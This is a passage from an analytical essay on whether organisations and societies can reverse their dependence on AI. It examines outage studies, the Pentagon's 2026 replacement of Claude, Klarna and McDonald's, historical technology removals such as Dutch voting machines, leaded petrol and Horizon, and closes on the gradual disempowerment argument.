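A short absence can make dependence look milder than it is, because people can wait for AI to come back. One of the diarists had put tasks off, planning to start them after the study. The imaginary office that handles 2,000 cases a day with AI and 500 by hand would fall 1,500 cases behind during a one-day outage. If its staff then worked overtime to clear 200 extra cases a day, they would catch up in seven and a half working days, and the outage would hardly be visible in the month's figures. If the loss were permanent, the office would fall another 1,500 cases behind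 every working day, which is more than overtime could make up.

The same short absence can also exaggerate the difficulty, because people have little time to adapt. Most of the discomfort in the diary study came from working more slowly than participants had come to expect, and they might have adjusted within a few weeks. One participant thought people would talk to each other more if the study went on for a year. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* acknowledges that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but warns that in a sudden outage, a doctor or pilot may need the skill before there is time to relearn it.

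Losses should shrink from week to week if people are adapting, and grow if the work they postponed starts to hold them up. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures are the only ones here that cover a long enough period to check for either pattern. For Italian developers as a whole, output was 7.9 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, 2.9 per cent in the second, 0.7 per cent in the third and 7.4 per cent in the fourth. Only the first week's fall is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the figures don't establish that developers adapted for three weeks and then got worse. A ban lasting several months might have shown a trend.

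Short tests are more useful for finding out whether people still have a skill. A developer who can fix a bug without AI hasn't lost the ability, and a team in which nobody can fix it would need training or new staff. Neither result shows how much work the team could sustain without AI for a year. A failed attempt also doesn't show that people couldn't learn, because none of these studies gave them time to do so.

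All of this evidence also concerns individuals whose surroundings stayed the same. The Korean participants gave up AI while their colleagues kept it, which put them at a competitive disadvantage they wouldn't have faced if everyone had stopped together. But their employers and professors didn't have to change any staffing plans, contracts or connected software, which could be the most expensive part of giving up AI. An employer who expects AI to be back within days has no reason to hire anyone to replace it, so even a very disruptive outage can't show whether the organisation could reorganise to work without AI.

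## Can an organisation take out an AI system it relies on?

On 27 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. He called the decision final, so the Pentagon had to change its software, contracts and training, which the Korean diarists' employers did not have to do.

Claude hadn't failed when the government decided to remove it. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*, by Judson, Wingrove and Eastland,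 reports that Hegseth's announcement gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. The government therefore aimed from the start to replace Claude rather than work without AI.

### How Claude became hard to remove

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In February 2026, Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

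A source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*) that Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis.

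The Pentagon's leaders seem to have recognised this dependence only in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude for the military, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that Anthropic might one day cut off access. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael went to Hegseth, and that the leadership was shocked to find itself "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

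Star and Ruhleder observed that people notice infrastructure when it breaks. Here, the thought of a breakdown was enough to make people notice the dependence, but they still didn't know how large it was. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that in late February the Pentagon was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools.

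### A six-month deadline that took seven months

Before the order, Defense One's sources thought the military might need at least three months to regain access to an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and at least 12 months to replace what Claude did. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaces another (Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026)). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

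The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
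| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent of the move is complete | End of September |
| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | None |

The final announcement came 220 days after Hegseth's order and 39 days after his original deadline. That was slower than the most optimistic forecast but much faster than Saunders expected. The Pentagon had a head start because it was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI in February. Officials may also have hurried the certification because the order came from the top of the department.

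Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than an agent, and couldn't fire a weapon. Her description suggests that Claude was fairly easy to separate from that software.

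The work people had built around Claude was harder to move. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One source told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Defense One's sources said operators would also need to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, work out again how to share it with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new models worked as expected.

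Officials and contractors also had to find every use of Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that one of its applications uses Claude. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, said contractors would also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A large company with hundreds of suppliers would probably have to do a similar search, though an office with one AI contract can skip it.

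Orders also went out slowly. The Air Force issued its own on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some parts of the military moved sooner. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

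Davies told officials to start with the most critical systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. That made sense if Claude was as dangerous to those systems as she claimed, but it gave staff little chance to practise removing it from systems where mistakes would matter less. She could grant exemptions for work that directly supported national security and had no viable alternative.

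### Why users delayed

Many users didn't want to give Claude up. Some told Reuters it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. By adding workflows after the removal order, these employees were making Claude harder to replace.

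Some of the delay was reasonable because the policy might change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to another supplier and leaving Claude in a way that would let them return to it. Like the firm in Dixit's model, they had a reason to put off an expensive change that they might soon have to undo.

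MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the broader government restrictions, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company on 25 September, four days before the department's deadline. Until the second ruling, a contractor that had spent heavily on removing Claude might still have wasted the money.

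Retraining also carries a risk beyond the time it takes. People who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users would have the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude's strengths.

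### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements across its classified systems. If both accounts are right, Maven either moved before other classified systems or switched during the summer.

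However, TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting, says anonymous sources told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before the announcement of 5 October. The sources said that Claude also supported operations against Iran. They described it as part of Maven, where Claude and other language models helped analysts identify possible targets. Kahn told the BBC that this deep integration had made it difficult to remove Claude quickly.

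These accounts conflict if Claude was still working inside Maven in late September. But Palantir may have made other models the default months earlier while some users kept access to Claude. The intelligence work could also have been part of the 10 per cent that Michael said hadn't moved. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, and the BBC's sources may have seen only part of the department. Records of which model answered each request in Maven would settle the matter.

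Even the end date is slightly uncertain. The department told MeriTalk, without qualification, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". In November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it wasn't doing so for "war activities" or for things Anthropic refused to do, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which leaves room for other uses.

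### Replacement without reversal

The Pentagon replaced an AI system that its staff valued, and although the replacement was late, it happened during a war. This is good evidence that an organisation can sometimes remove a model after building it into everyday operations. It is little evidence of whether the Pentagon could work without AI, because it switched to models from OpenAI and xAI.

Suppose the 50 workers in the imaginary office switch to a worse AI system, and each handles 30 cases a day instead of 40. Together they can still complete 1,500 cases a day, three times as many as by hand. An office could therefore pass a test of replacing its AI system, with moderate losses, and still be unable to go back to working without one.

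For the military, reversal would have meant asking people to examine a thousand potential targets a day, or accepting far fewer. It would not have had to certify new models and learn their quirks, but it would have had to recruit and train analysts. Some tasks would have been the same, such as finding every hidden use of Claude. The seven months are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long reversal would take.

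In one small reversal, staff were in some cases searching large sets of data by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of asking Claude, an official told Reuters in March. At least some people could still do this less than two years after Claude entered classified work. Judging whether the manual method was acceptable would require knowing how many searches they completed, how long each took and what they missed.

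Dependence on AI may have grown during the removal. At a defence conference in September, one US official told Vincent that he refused to look at work his team hadn't run through AI at least once, because he wanted to force them to learn to use it. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department needed several. Using several should make it easier to drop a supplier next time. Lockheed Martin had already said it expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on one supplier's language model (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

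It is hard to tell how much the Pentagon lost by replacing Claude. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with his own Claude subscription. But he attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's AI platform, where he couldn't build agents or connect AI to his inbox, so his comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

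Outside the Pentagon, the withdrawal didn't last. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but in October the company announced a new government-wide discount agreement. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's claim that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, which nobody has independently verified. If the figure is roughly right, the president's order, which a court later rejected in part, did not stop civilian agencies from using a product they wanted.

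### Companies that gave work back to people

Some companies have returned work from AI to people. In 2021, McDonald's began testing an IBM system for taking spoken drive-through orders, and later extended it to more than 100 American restaurants. Customers posted videos of its absurd mistakes. In June 2024 the company told its franchisees that it would end the test by 26 July, and employees went back to taking the orders. McDonald's said, however, that it still expected automated ordering to have a future in its restaurants.

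In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones, and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank apologised, cancelled the cuts and admitted that it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs.

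The bank reversed a staffing decision but didn't announce that it was giving up the bot. In the imaginary office, this would mean stopping just before reducing N, the number of workers. The bank still had the people and their skills, so it could back out easily.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had gone further. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two-thirds of its customer-service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

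Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle most enquiries after the company restored a service that customers missed, although news reports often presented the move as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch. To show that it could reverse its dependence on AI, Klarna would have to hand the assistant's share of the chats to people and still answer customers acceptably fast.

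### Why failures are easier to undo

McDonald's ended its test before automated ordering had spread to most of its restaurants. Commonwealth Bank's bot was only weeks old. At both companies, the people who had done the work were still available, and the failure was easy to see. McDonald's customers received the wrong food, and the bank's team leaders were answering phones.

An AI system that performs badly is also easier to give up for economic reasons. The firm loses little benefit by removing it, and managers have less reason to reorganise around it, which keeps the cost of leaving low. A successful system brings more benefit and gives managers more reason to reorganise around it, so it is harder to give up. Companies that have abandoned AI are therefore a misleading sample for judging how hard it would be for satisfied users to leave.

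The Pentagon's experience is useful because Claude was popular and the reason for removing it came from outside, but the Pentagon had other AI models to turn to. McDonald's gave the work back to people, but it had been disappointed with its AI. None of these organisations gave up a successful, deeply absorbed AI system and returned the whole job to people, which would be a harder test.

### Would these exits work after ten years?

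Some of the advantages these companies had would disappear over time. If a customer-service centre kept 300 people alongside its AI and 30 per cent of them left each year, whatever their experience, 210 of the original workers would remain after one year and only about eight after ten. If 10 per cent left each year, about 105 would remain after ten years.

A customer-service centre that removed its AI system could hire experienced people as long as other companies still employed them. Klarna could recruit in 2025 because many customer-service centres still relied on human agents. If most centres automated over the next decade, a company that wanted to return to human agents would have to train beginners. Training might take a few weeks for simple enquiries, but much longer for work such as intelligence analysis.

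The assistant's failures might also become harder to notice. Klarna's managers and customers could compare it with the human service they had known a year or two earlier. After ten years, few people would remember how quickly and accurately human agents solved problems, and customers might assume that poor answers were normal. The company could keep a basis for comparison by sending a small random share of enquiries to human agents every month and recording the results.

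People who still do part of the work can train others. Klarna's human agents still handled a substantial share of its chats, so it has a better starting point than a company with no agents. But if AI takes all the simple enquiries, new staff have to start with the difficult ones. The company may then need to reserve some easy work for them, even though the AI could do it more cheaply.

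## Have other embedded technologies been removed?

By 1890 Americans had been building railways for about sixty years, far longer than any company has relied on modern AI. If people could have managed without railways, or have removed other technologies just as deeply embedded, the claim that dependence on AI is irreversible looks much weaker.

### What America would have lost without railways

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel tested the belief, once held by many historians, that railways were indispensable to American growth. He worked out how goods would have travelled without them, by river, canal and wagon. According to National Review, wagons were so expensive that Fogel thought farming would have paid only within about 40 miles of navigable water. But 76 per cent of the farmland of 1890 lay that close to a river or to a canal that was or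 had been in use. Fogel also considered some 5,000 miles of canals that engineers could have built but never did, which would have reached most of the rest.

He measured what railways contributed as a "social saving", the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without them:

social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried by rail.

Suppose railways carry 100 tons at $1 a ton, and boats and wagons would charge $1.30. The social saving, which is the extra cost of sending the same 100 tons without railways, is $30. This overstates the loss because people would send less at the higher price. If they sent 80 tons, they would pay $24 more for those. The other 20 tons were worth sending at $1 but not at $1.30, so giving them up costs between nothing and 30 cents a ton, or about $3 in total. The real loss is therefore about $27. The Minneapolis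 Fed's *railroad redux* reports that Fogel's estimate for the whole economy was no more than 5 per cent of gross output in 1890.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate that without railways, American productivity would have been 25 per cent lower in 1880 and 28 per cent lower in 1890. They compared counties as the network grew, and found that those whose access to markets improved more also grew faster. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* compares their result with Fogel's, whose method suggests a loss of about 3 per cent in 1880.

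The difference comes from what happened in factories. Social saving is calculated as if the rest of the economy already worked efficiently, so cheaper freight is worth only what it saves on freight. According to a project summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, many producers were using less labour and material than was efficient. For example, a workshop might be able to turn another $100 of labour and timber into $120 of furniture but be unable to reach enough buyers. If a railway leads it to expand, the economy gains $20 on top of any savings on freight.

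The Becker Friedman Institute notes that much of the gain in the larger estimate came through growth in the national population, so part of the loss reflects people who would have lived elsewhere. It also reports that railway companies captured only 8 per cent of society's return on the money invested in them. If AI is similar, firms' spending on it will be a poor guide to what they and their customers would lose by giving it up.

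The main weakness of Fogel's estimate as a guide to reversal, though, is that he imagined an America that had never built railways. In that America, farmers and manufacturers would have settled near water from the start, and somebody would have dug the extra canals. Removing the railways in 1890 would have stranded cities such as Denver and Atlanta, which had grown up far from any useful waterway. The two British estimates for satellite navigation differed for the same reason. Fogel's 5 per cent, if it is right, describes the loss that might remain after decades of rebuilding and leaves out the exit cost.

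### Alternatives that people overlook

The historian David Edgerton generalised Fogel's approach in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He argues that people credit a technology with everything they do with it, as if they would otherwise have done nothing. Its actual contribution is its often modest advantage over the next best method. People also tend to forget how long the next best method stays in use. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with hundreds of thousands of horses. Condoms lost ground to the contraceptive pill in the 1960s and regained it after AIDS appeared.

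The imaginary office could handle only a quarter of its load by hand, but Edgerton's argument implies that working by hand isn't its only alternative to AI. If ordinary software with fixed rules could fill in forms and catch obvious errors, each worker might manage 20 cases a day instead of ten. The office could then handle half its load without AI, though it would still depend on computers.

However, an alternative that already exists is more useful than one that people could have developed. Condom makers were still in business when demand returned, whereas the 5,000 miles of canals existed only in Fogel's calculations. If the office had to commission its rule-based software after the AI had gone, its situation would be closer to the canal example.

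### Dutch voters go back to paper

The clearest example of people giving up an embedded technology and returning to an older practice comes from the Netherlands. By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used voting computers made by Nedap. That October, a campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access to a machine could swap its memory chips and falsify the result. The group also showed that radio signals from the machine could reveal how a person had voted.

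In September 2007, an official commission reported that votes needed a paper record that people could check, and the government withdrew its approval of the machines. The commission had suggested a new device that would print ballots for voters to inspect, but in May 2008, about 19 months after the broadcast, the government decided against developing it and chose paper and red pencils.

Nearly all of the Netherlands had adopted voting machines, but little else depended on them. Municipalities still had polling stations, lists of voters and staff for election day. Marking a ballot takes no training, and volunteers can learn to count in an evening. Since elections come only every year or so, officials also had time to prepare for the next one. Returning to paper made the count slower and required more people, which the Dutch accepted. Officials still use software to add up the totals from different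 places.

Widespread use alone did little to make the Dutch voting machines hard to remove. Paper would have been a much worse replacement if the Dutch had also let voters change their choice online until the last minute, or promised results within ten minutes of the polls closing.

### Removing lead and CFCs while everything kept running

Going back to petrol as it was before lead would have required changing the engines. In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Carmakers then built more powerful engines that needed knock-resistant fuel. The same researchers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, so lead was never the only option, as Edgerton might have predicted.

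American regulators removed lead from petrol gradually. From the mid-1970s, most new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Leaded petrol ruined the converters, so filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded fuel while the older cars wore out. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a much stricter limit on lead would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits several times as large. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

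Refiners replaced the lead in petrol with other additives and extra processing. The removal isn't complete, because many small piston-engine aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were harder to replace because people used them in many ways, including to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, expand foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened them. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010 with several billion dollars in aid from rich countries.

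No single substitute replaced CFCs. Some sprays went back to hand pumps. Electronics makers found ways to solder that required no cleaning afterwards, so they no longer needed a solvent. Most refrigeration companies switched to related chemicals that do less or no harm to ozone, but many of these are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce some of them. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Even a successful withdrawal therefore required continued monitoring of the air.

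Both removals relied more on waiting for old equipment to wear out than on sacrifice. A motorist who bought a new car in 1980 gave up leaded petrol without having to scrap anything. Office routines don't wear out in the same way. If an insurer waits for its AI-based procedures to fall out of use, its staff will probably develop new ones around the same AI.

### Huawei's equipment in British networks

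In July 2020 the British government ordered mobile operators to remove all equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government acted because American sanctions on Huawei's chips had made the equipment harder to vet. Executives from BT and Vodafone had told members of parliament that they needed at least five years, and preferably seven. BT's technology chief warned that removing the equipment in three years would cause blackouts for customers across the country, including those using older networks. Much of the early 5G equipment depended on 4G equipment at the same sites, so engineers often had to replace both.

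The government expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. It extended an earlier deadline, for the core of the network, from January to December 2023, but BT still missed it. The final deadline has not yet passed. The order also leaves some Huawei equipment in place in older mobile networks and in broadband.

In the United States, Congress initially provided $1.9 billion for removal and replacement, but the regulator estimated the eligible costs at nearly $5 billion. Congress didn't cover the difference until December 2024. Until then, the affected operators, many of them small rural companies, couldn't be sure they could pay to replace any Huawei equipment they removed.

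In both countries, operators bought from Huawei's competitors, so this was a replacement, like the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

### The system that outlasted its scandal

Britain's post offices still use Horizon, the software that has run their tills and accounts since 1999. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, were wrongly prosecuted after faulty Horizon software made money appear to be missing. Computer Weekly published the first sub-postmasters' stories in 2009, and a High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that the early version of Horizon was unreliable. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that people affected by the scandal had received about £1,731 million in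 redress by the end of September 2026.

The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) explains why the company couldn't simply hand Horizon to a supplier other than Fujitsu. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. Its code is in outdated versions of programming languages, and its parts are so closely joined that changing one is difficult. Other postal systems exist, but the Post Office said none would meet all its needs without a lot of extra development.

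This explanation deserves some caution because the Post Office had a legal reason to give it. British procurement law let it extend the contract without competition if technical or economic reasons prevented a change of supplier. The Post Office also caused some of the difficulty itself. In July 2024 Dan Walton, who ran the Post Office account at Fujitsu, complained that the Post Office still needed to appoint an exit manager and was focusing on getting an extension instead of planning to leave. Fujitsu had its own reputation to protect, but the dates are consistent with Walton's complaint. A 2021 Post Office notice described an agreement under which the contract would end in March 2024, or a year later if the Post Office wanted. The Post Office then extended it to March 2026, and again to March 2027 for another £41 million.

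By then, the Post Office had failed twice to reduce its reliance on Fujitsu. It expected to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to the cloud by March 2023, but the project ran into trouble and managers had to extend the data centre services as well. The Post Office also spent about four years building its own replacement for Horizon, New Branch IT. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that it dropped this system for two outside contracts worth £492 million including tax.

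The Post Office plans to replace Horizon's supplier before it replaces the software. Accenture, a consultancy, will take over running Horizon, and the Post Office has agreed with Fujitsu on a handover in summer 2027. OneView Commerce has a £141 million contract, before tax, for new counter software (OneView Commerce, 2026). Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, from August 2026, says that more than 11,500 branches will get the new software in phases but that detailed timelines are still being worked out. According to a Computer Weekly article republished by the Arabic news site Alteef, the Post Office's technology chief, Paul Anastassi, expects Horizon to be gone entirely by 2030, which would be more than ten years after the High Court ruling.

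A working replacement isn't always enough to retire an old system, as a British police database shows. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* reports that the Police National Computer dates from 1974 and should have been replaced by 2020. Its successor now works, but the government is paying to run both while it moves over every organisation and computer system connected to the old one. It hopes to switch the old one off in late 2027 or early 2028. This fits Michel Callon's proposition that an arrangement becomes harder to change as its connections multiply.

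### How the five removals compare

| | How embedded | Who ordered removal | Time taken | Cost | What took its place | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting computers | About 90% of voters, few connected systems | National government | 19 months from exposure to the final decision | Discarded machines, more counting staff | Paper and pencil | Yes for voting, but software still adds up totals |
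| CFCs | Cooling, foam, sprays and cleaning | Governments, by treaty | 23 years from the treaty to the end of most production | Billions of dollars | Other chemicals and some simpler methods | Nearly, though old products still leak |
| Leaded petrol | Most petrol engines | National governments | About 20 years in the US, over 45 worldwide | About $600 million for US refiners in one year | Unleaded petrol | Yes for cars, no for small aircraft |
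| Huawei in British 5G | Large parts of the mobile network | National government | Seven years allowed, to the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion (government estimate) | Other makers' equipment | Not yet, and older networks are partly exempt |
| Horizon | Over 11,500 branches, five kinds of business | The Post Office, after the scandal | About nine years if it goes by 2030 | £492 million in contracts, plus extensions | New software and a new operator | No |

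The costs in the table aren't comparable because they cover different periods and some are forecasts. The removal times also have different starting points. Even so, the number of users doesn't explain how long removal took. Dutch officials took less than two years to withdraw voting machines used by most of the country's voters, while a single company is still working to remove Horizon.

Only the Dutch fully returned to an older practice, although makers of some sprays partly did. All the other removals needed a substitute, and much of the time went into developing it, installing it or waiting for old equipment to disappear. The US Navy returned to celestial navigation but kept GPS, so it isn't a second full example.

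In most of these cases, people had little reason to attempt reversal in the strict sense, so the cases are weak evidence that it is rare. Motorists wanted to keep driving, and the objection was to the lead in their fuel. British operators wanted 5G without Huawei. The Dutch government objected that voters couldn't check what happened inside the machines. This was true of any voting computer of the time, so the government had a reason to give up the whole type of machine and not just Nedap's. Someone who objects to one company's AI will probably look for another company's. Only an objection that applies to AI in general, such as the loss of human skill or influence, gives people a reason to go without AI.

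### Why the successes can't be counted

These cases prove that people can remove some deeply embedded technologies, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Nobody has a representative sample of the technologies that people have tried to remove, so a claim such as "most technologies can be unwound" may be true but is unproven.

Suppose people try to remove 20 of 100 embedded technologies, mostly those that look easiest, and succeed with 15. The success rate among attempts is 75 per cent, but that is little guide to the other 80, which people may have left alone because removal looked hopeless. More than 15 of the 100 may still have been removable, since many of the 80 may have been worth keeping.

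The sample also favors famous cases. The ozone treaty is well known because it succeeded, and writers who want an encouraging example choose it far more readily than fossil fuels, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy after three decades of international climate agreements. Scandals such as Horizon skew the sample the other way, because they attract attention while an office that quietly goes back to a spreadsheet does not. The five cases also cover only two chemicals, one kind of hardware and two computer systems, almost all in rich countries with working courts and regulators.

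In a better study, researchers would choose the cases before knowing how they ended. They could list every large computer system that British government departments were running in 2000, record any later decisions to remove them, and find out what happened in each case. They would also need to separate replacement from reversal, because a department that replaces one system with another still depends on a computer system.

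The Netherlands removed voting machines from its elections, which shows that a technology can sometimes be removed after it has been built into everyday operations. AI could still be harder to remove than voting machines, and the cases offer some help in judging whether it is.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI used in offices resembles Horizon in that it can join many kinds of work in one system, outside companies often run it, and few people in the organisation may know everything that depends on it. Like Huawei's equipment, it comes from a small number of competing suppliers, which makes it easier to switch suppliers and gives users less reason to stop using AI. As with CFCs, a few large producers supply much of the market, so a government could act on the producers without visiting every user. Models that anyone can download and run make this approach less effective.

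A larger difference is that AI has many uses. Lead had one, as did voting computers, which were used only a few days a year. Companies use AI to write software, answer customers, sort applications and summarise reports, and a single model may do all four. A technology with many uses can still be removed, as CFCs were when industries found a separate alternative for each use. An insurer could likewise take AI out of claims decisions and leave it in marketing. But the uses of CFCs were largely independent, so a refrigerator maker could change its coolant whatever the makers of sprays did. If an insurer's claims team relies on software that AI wrote and on AI summaries of customers' calls, taking AI out of the final decision leaves much of the dependence in place.

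AI's role in judgement may be even harder to compare with anything in the table. Refiners could prove that a new fuel worked, because engineers measure resistance to knocking as a single number. Dutch officials could recount ballots. But when AI decides which benefit claims look suspicious or which patients need a specialist, there is often no agreed number to compare. The standard set by human decisions may also fade once people stop making them, as it could with Klarna's customer service.

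Horizon was only an accounting system, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall had to challenge the system with records that came largely from the system itself. Horizon stayed in place for so long partly because people without access to its inner workings had to prove it was wrong before anyone could argue about the cost of removing it.

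## Could a whole society withdraw from AI while others keep using it?

When the Dutch went back to paper ballots, no other country gained an advantage over them by keeping its voting computers. AI is harder for one country to give up alone because firms and armies use it to compete. A country that withdrew might grow more slowly and find it harder to defend itself. It would also need someone with the power to order the withdrawal, and under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, dependence on AI could take that power away.

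### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work, which gives employers and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove that need even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

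American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. Firms make what workers want because workers have money. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to serve workers. Strikers would lose their leverage because employers could manage without them, and boycotts would matter less if households bought a smaller share of what firms sold. Some of this could begin before AI does most of the work, since people may stop training for jobs they expect it to take.

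The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out along with the communities that held them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas even if the people who followed them fared badly. People who avoided AI might also be left out as more conversation and entertainment came to depend on it.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can apply a harsh law leniently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that used AI to watch and police its population would need fewer people who might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway is one exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its workers heavily.

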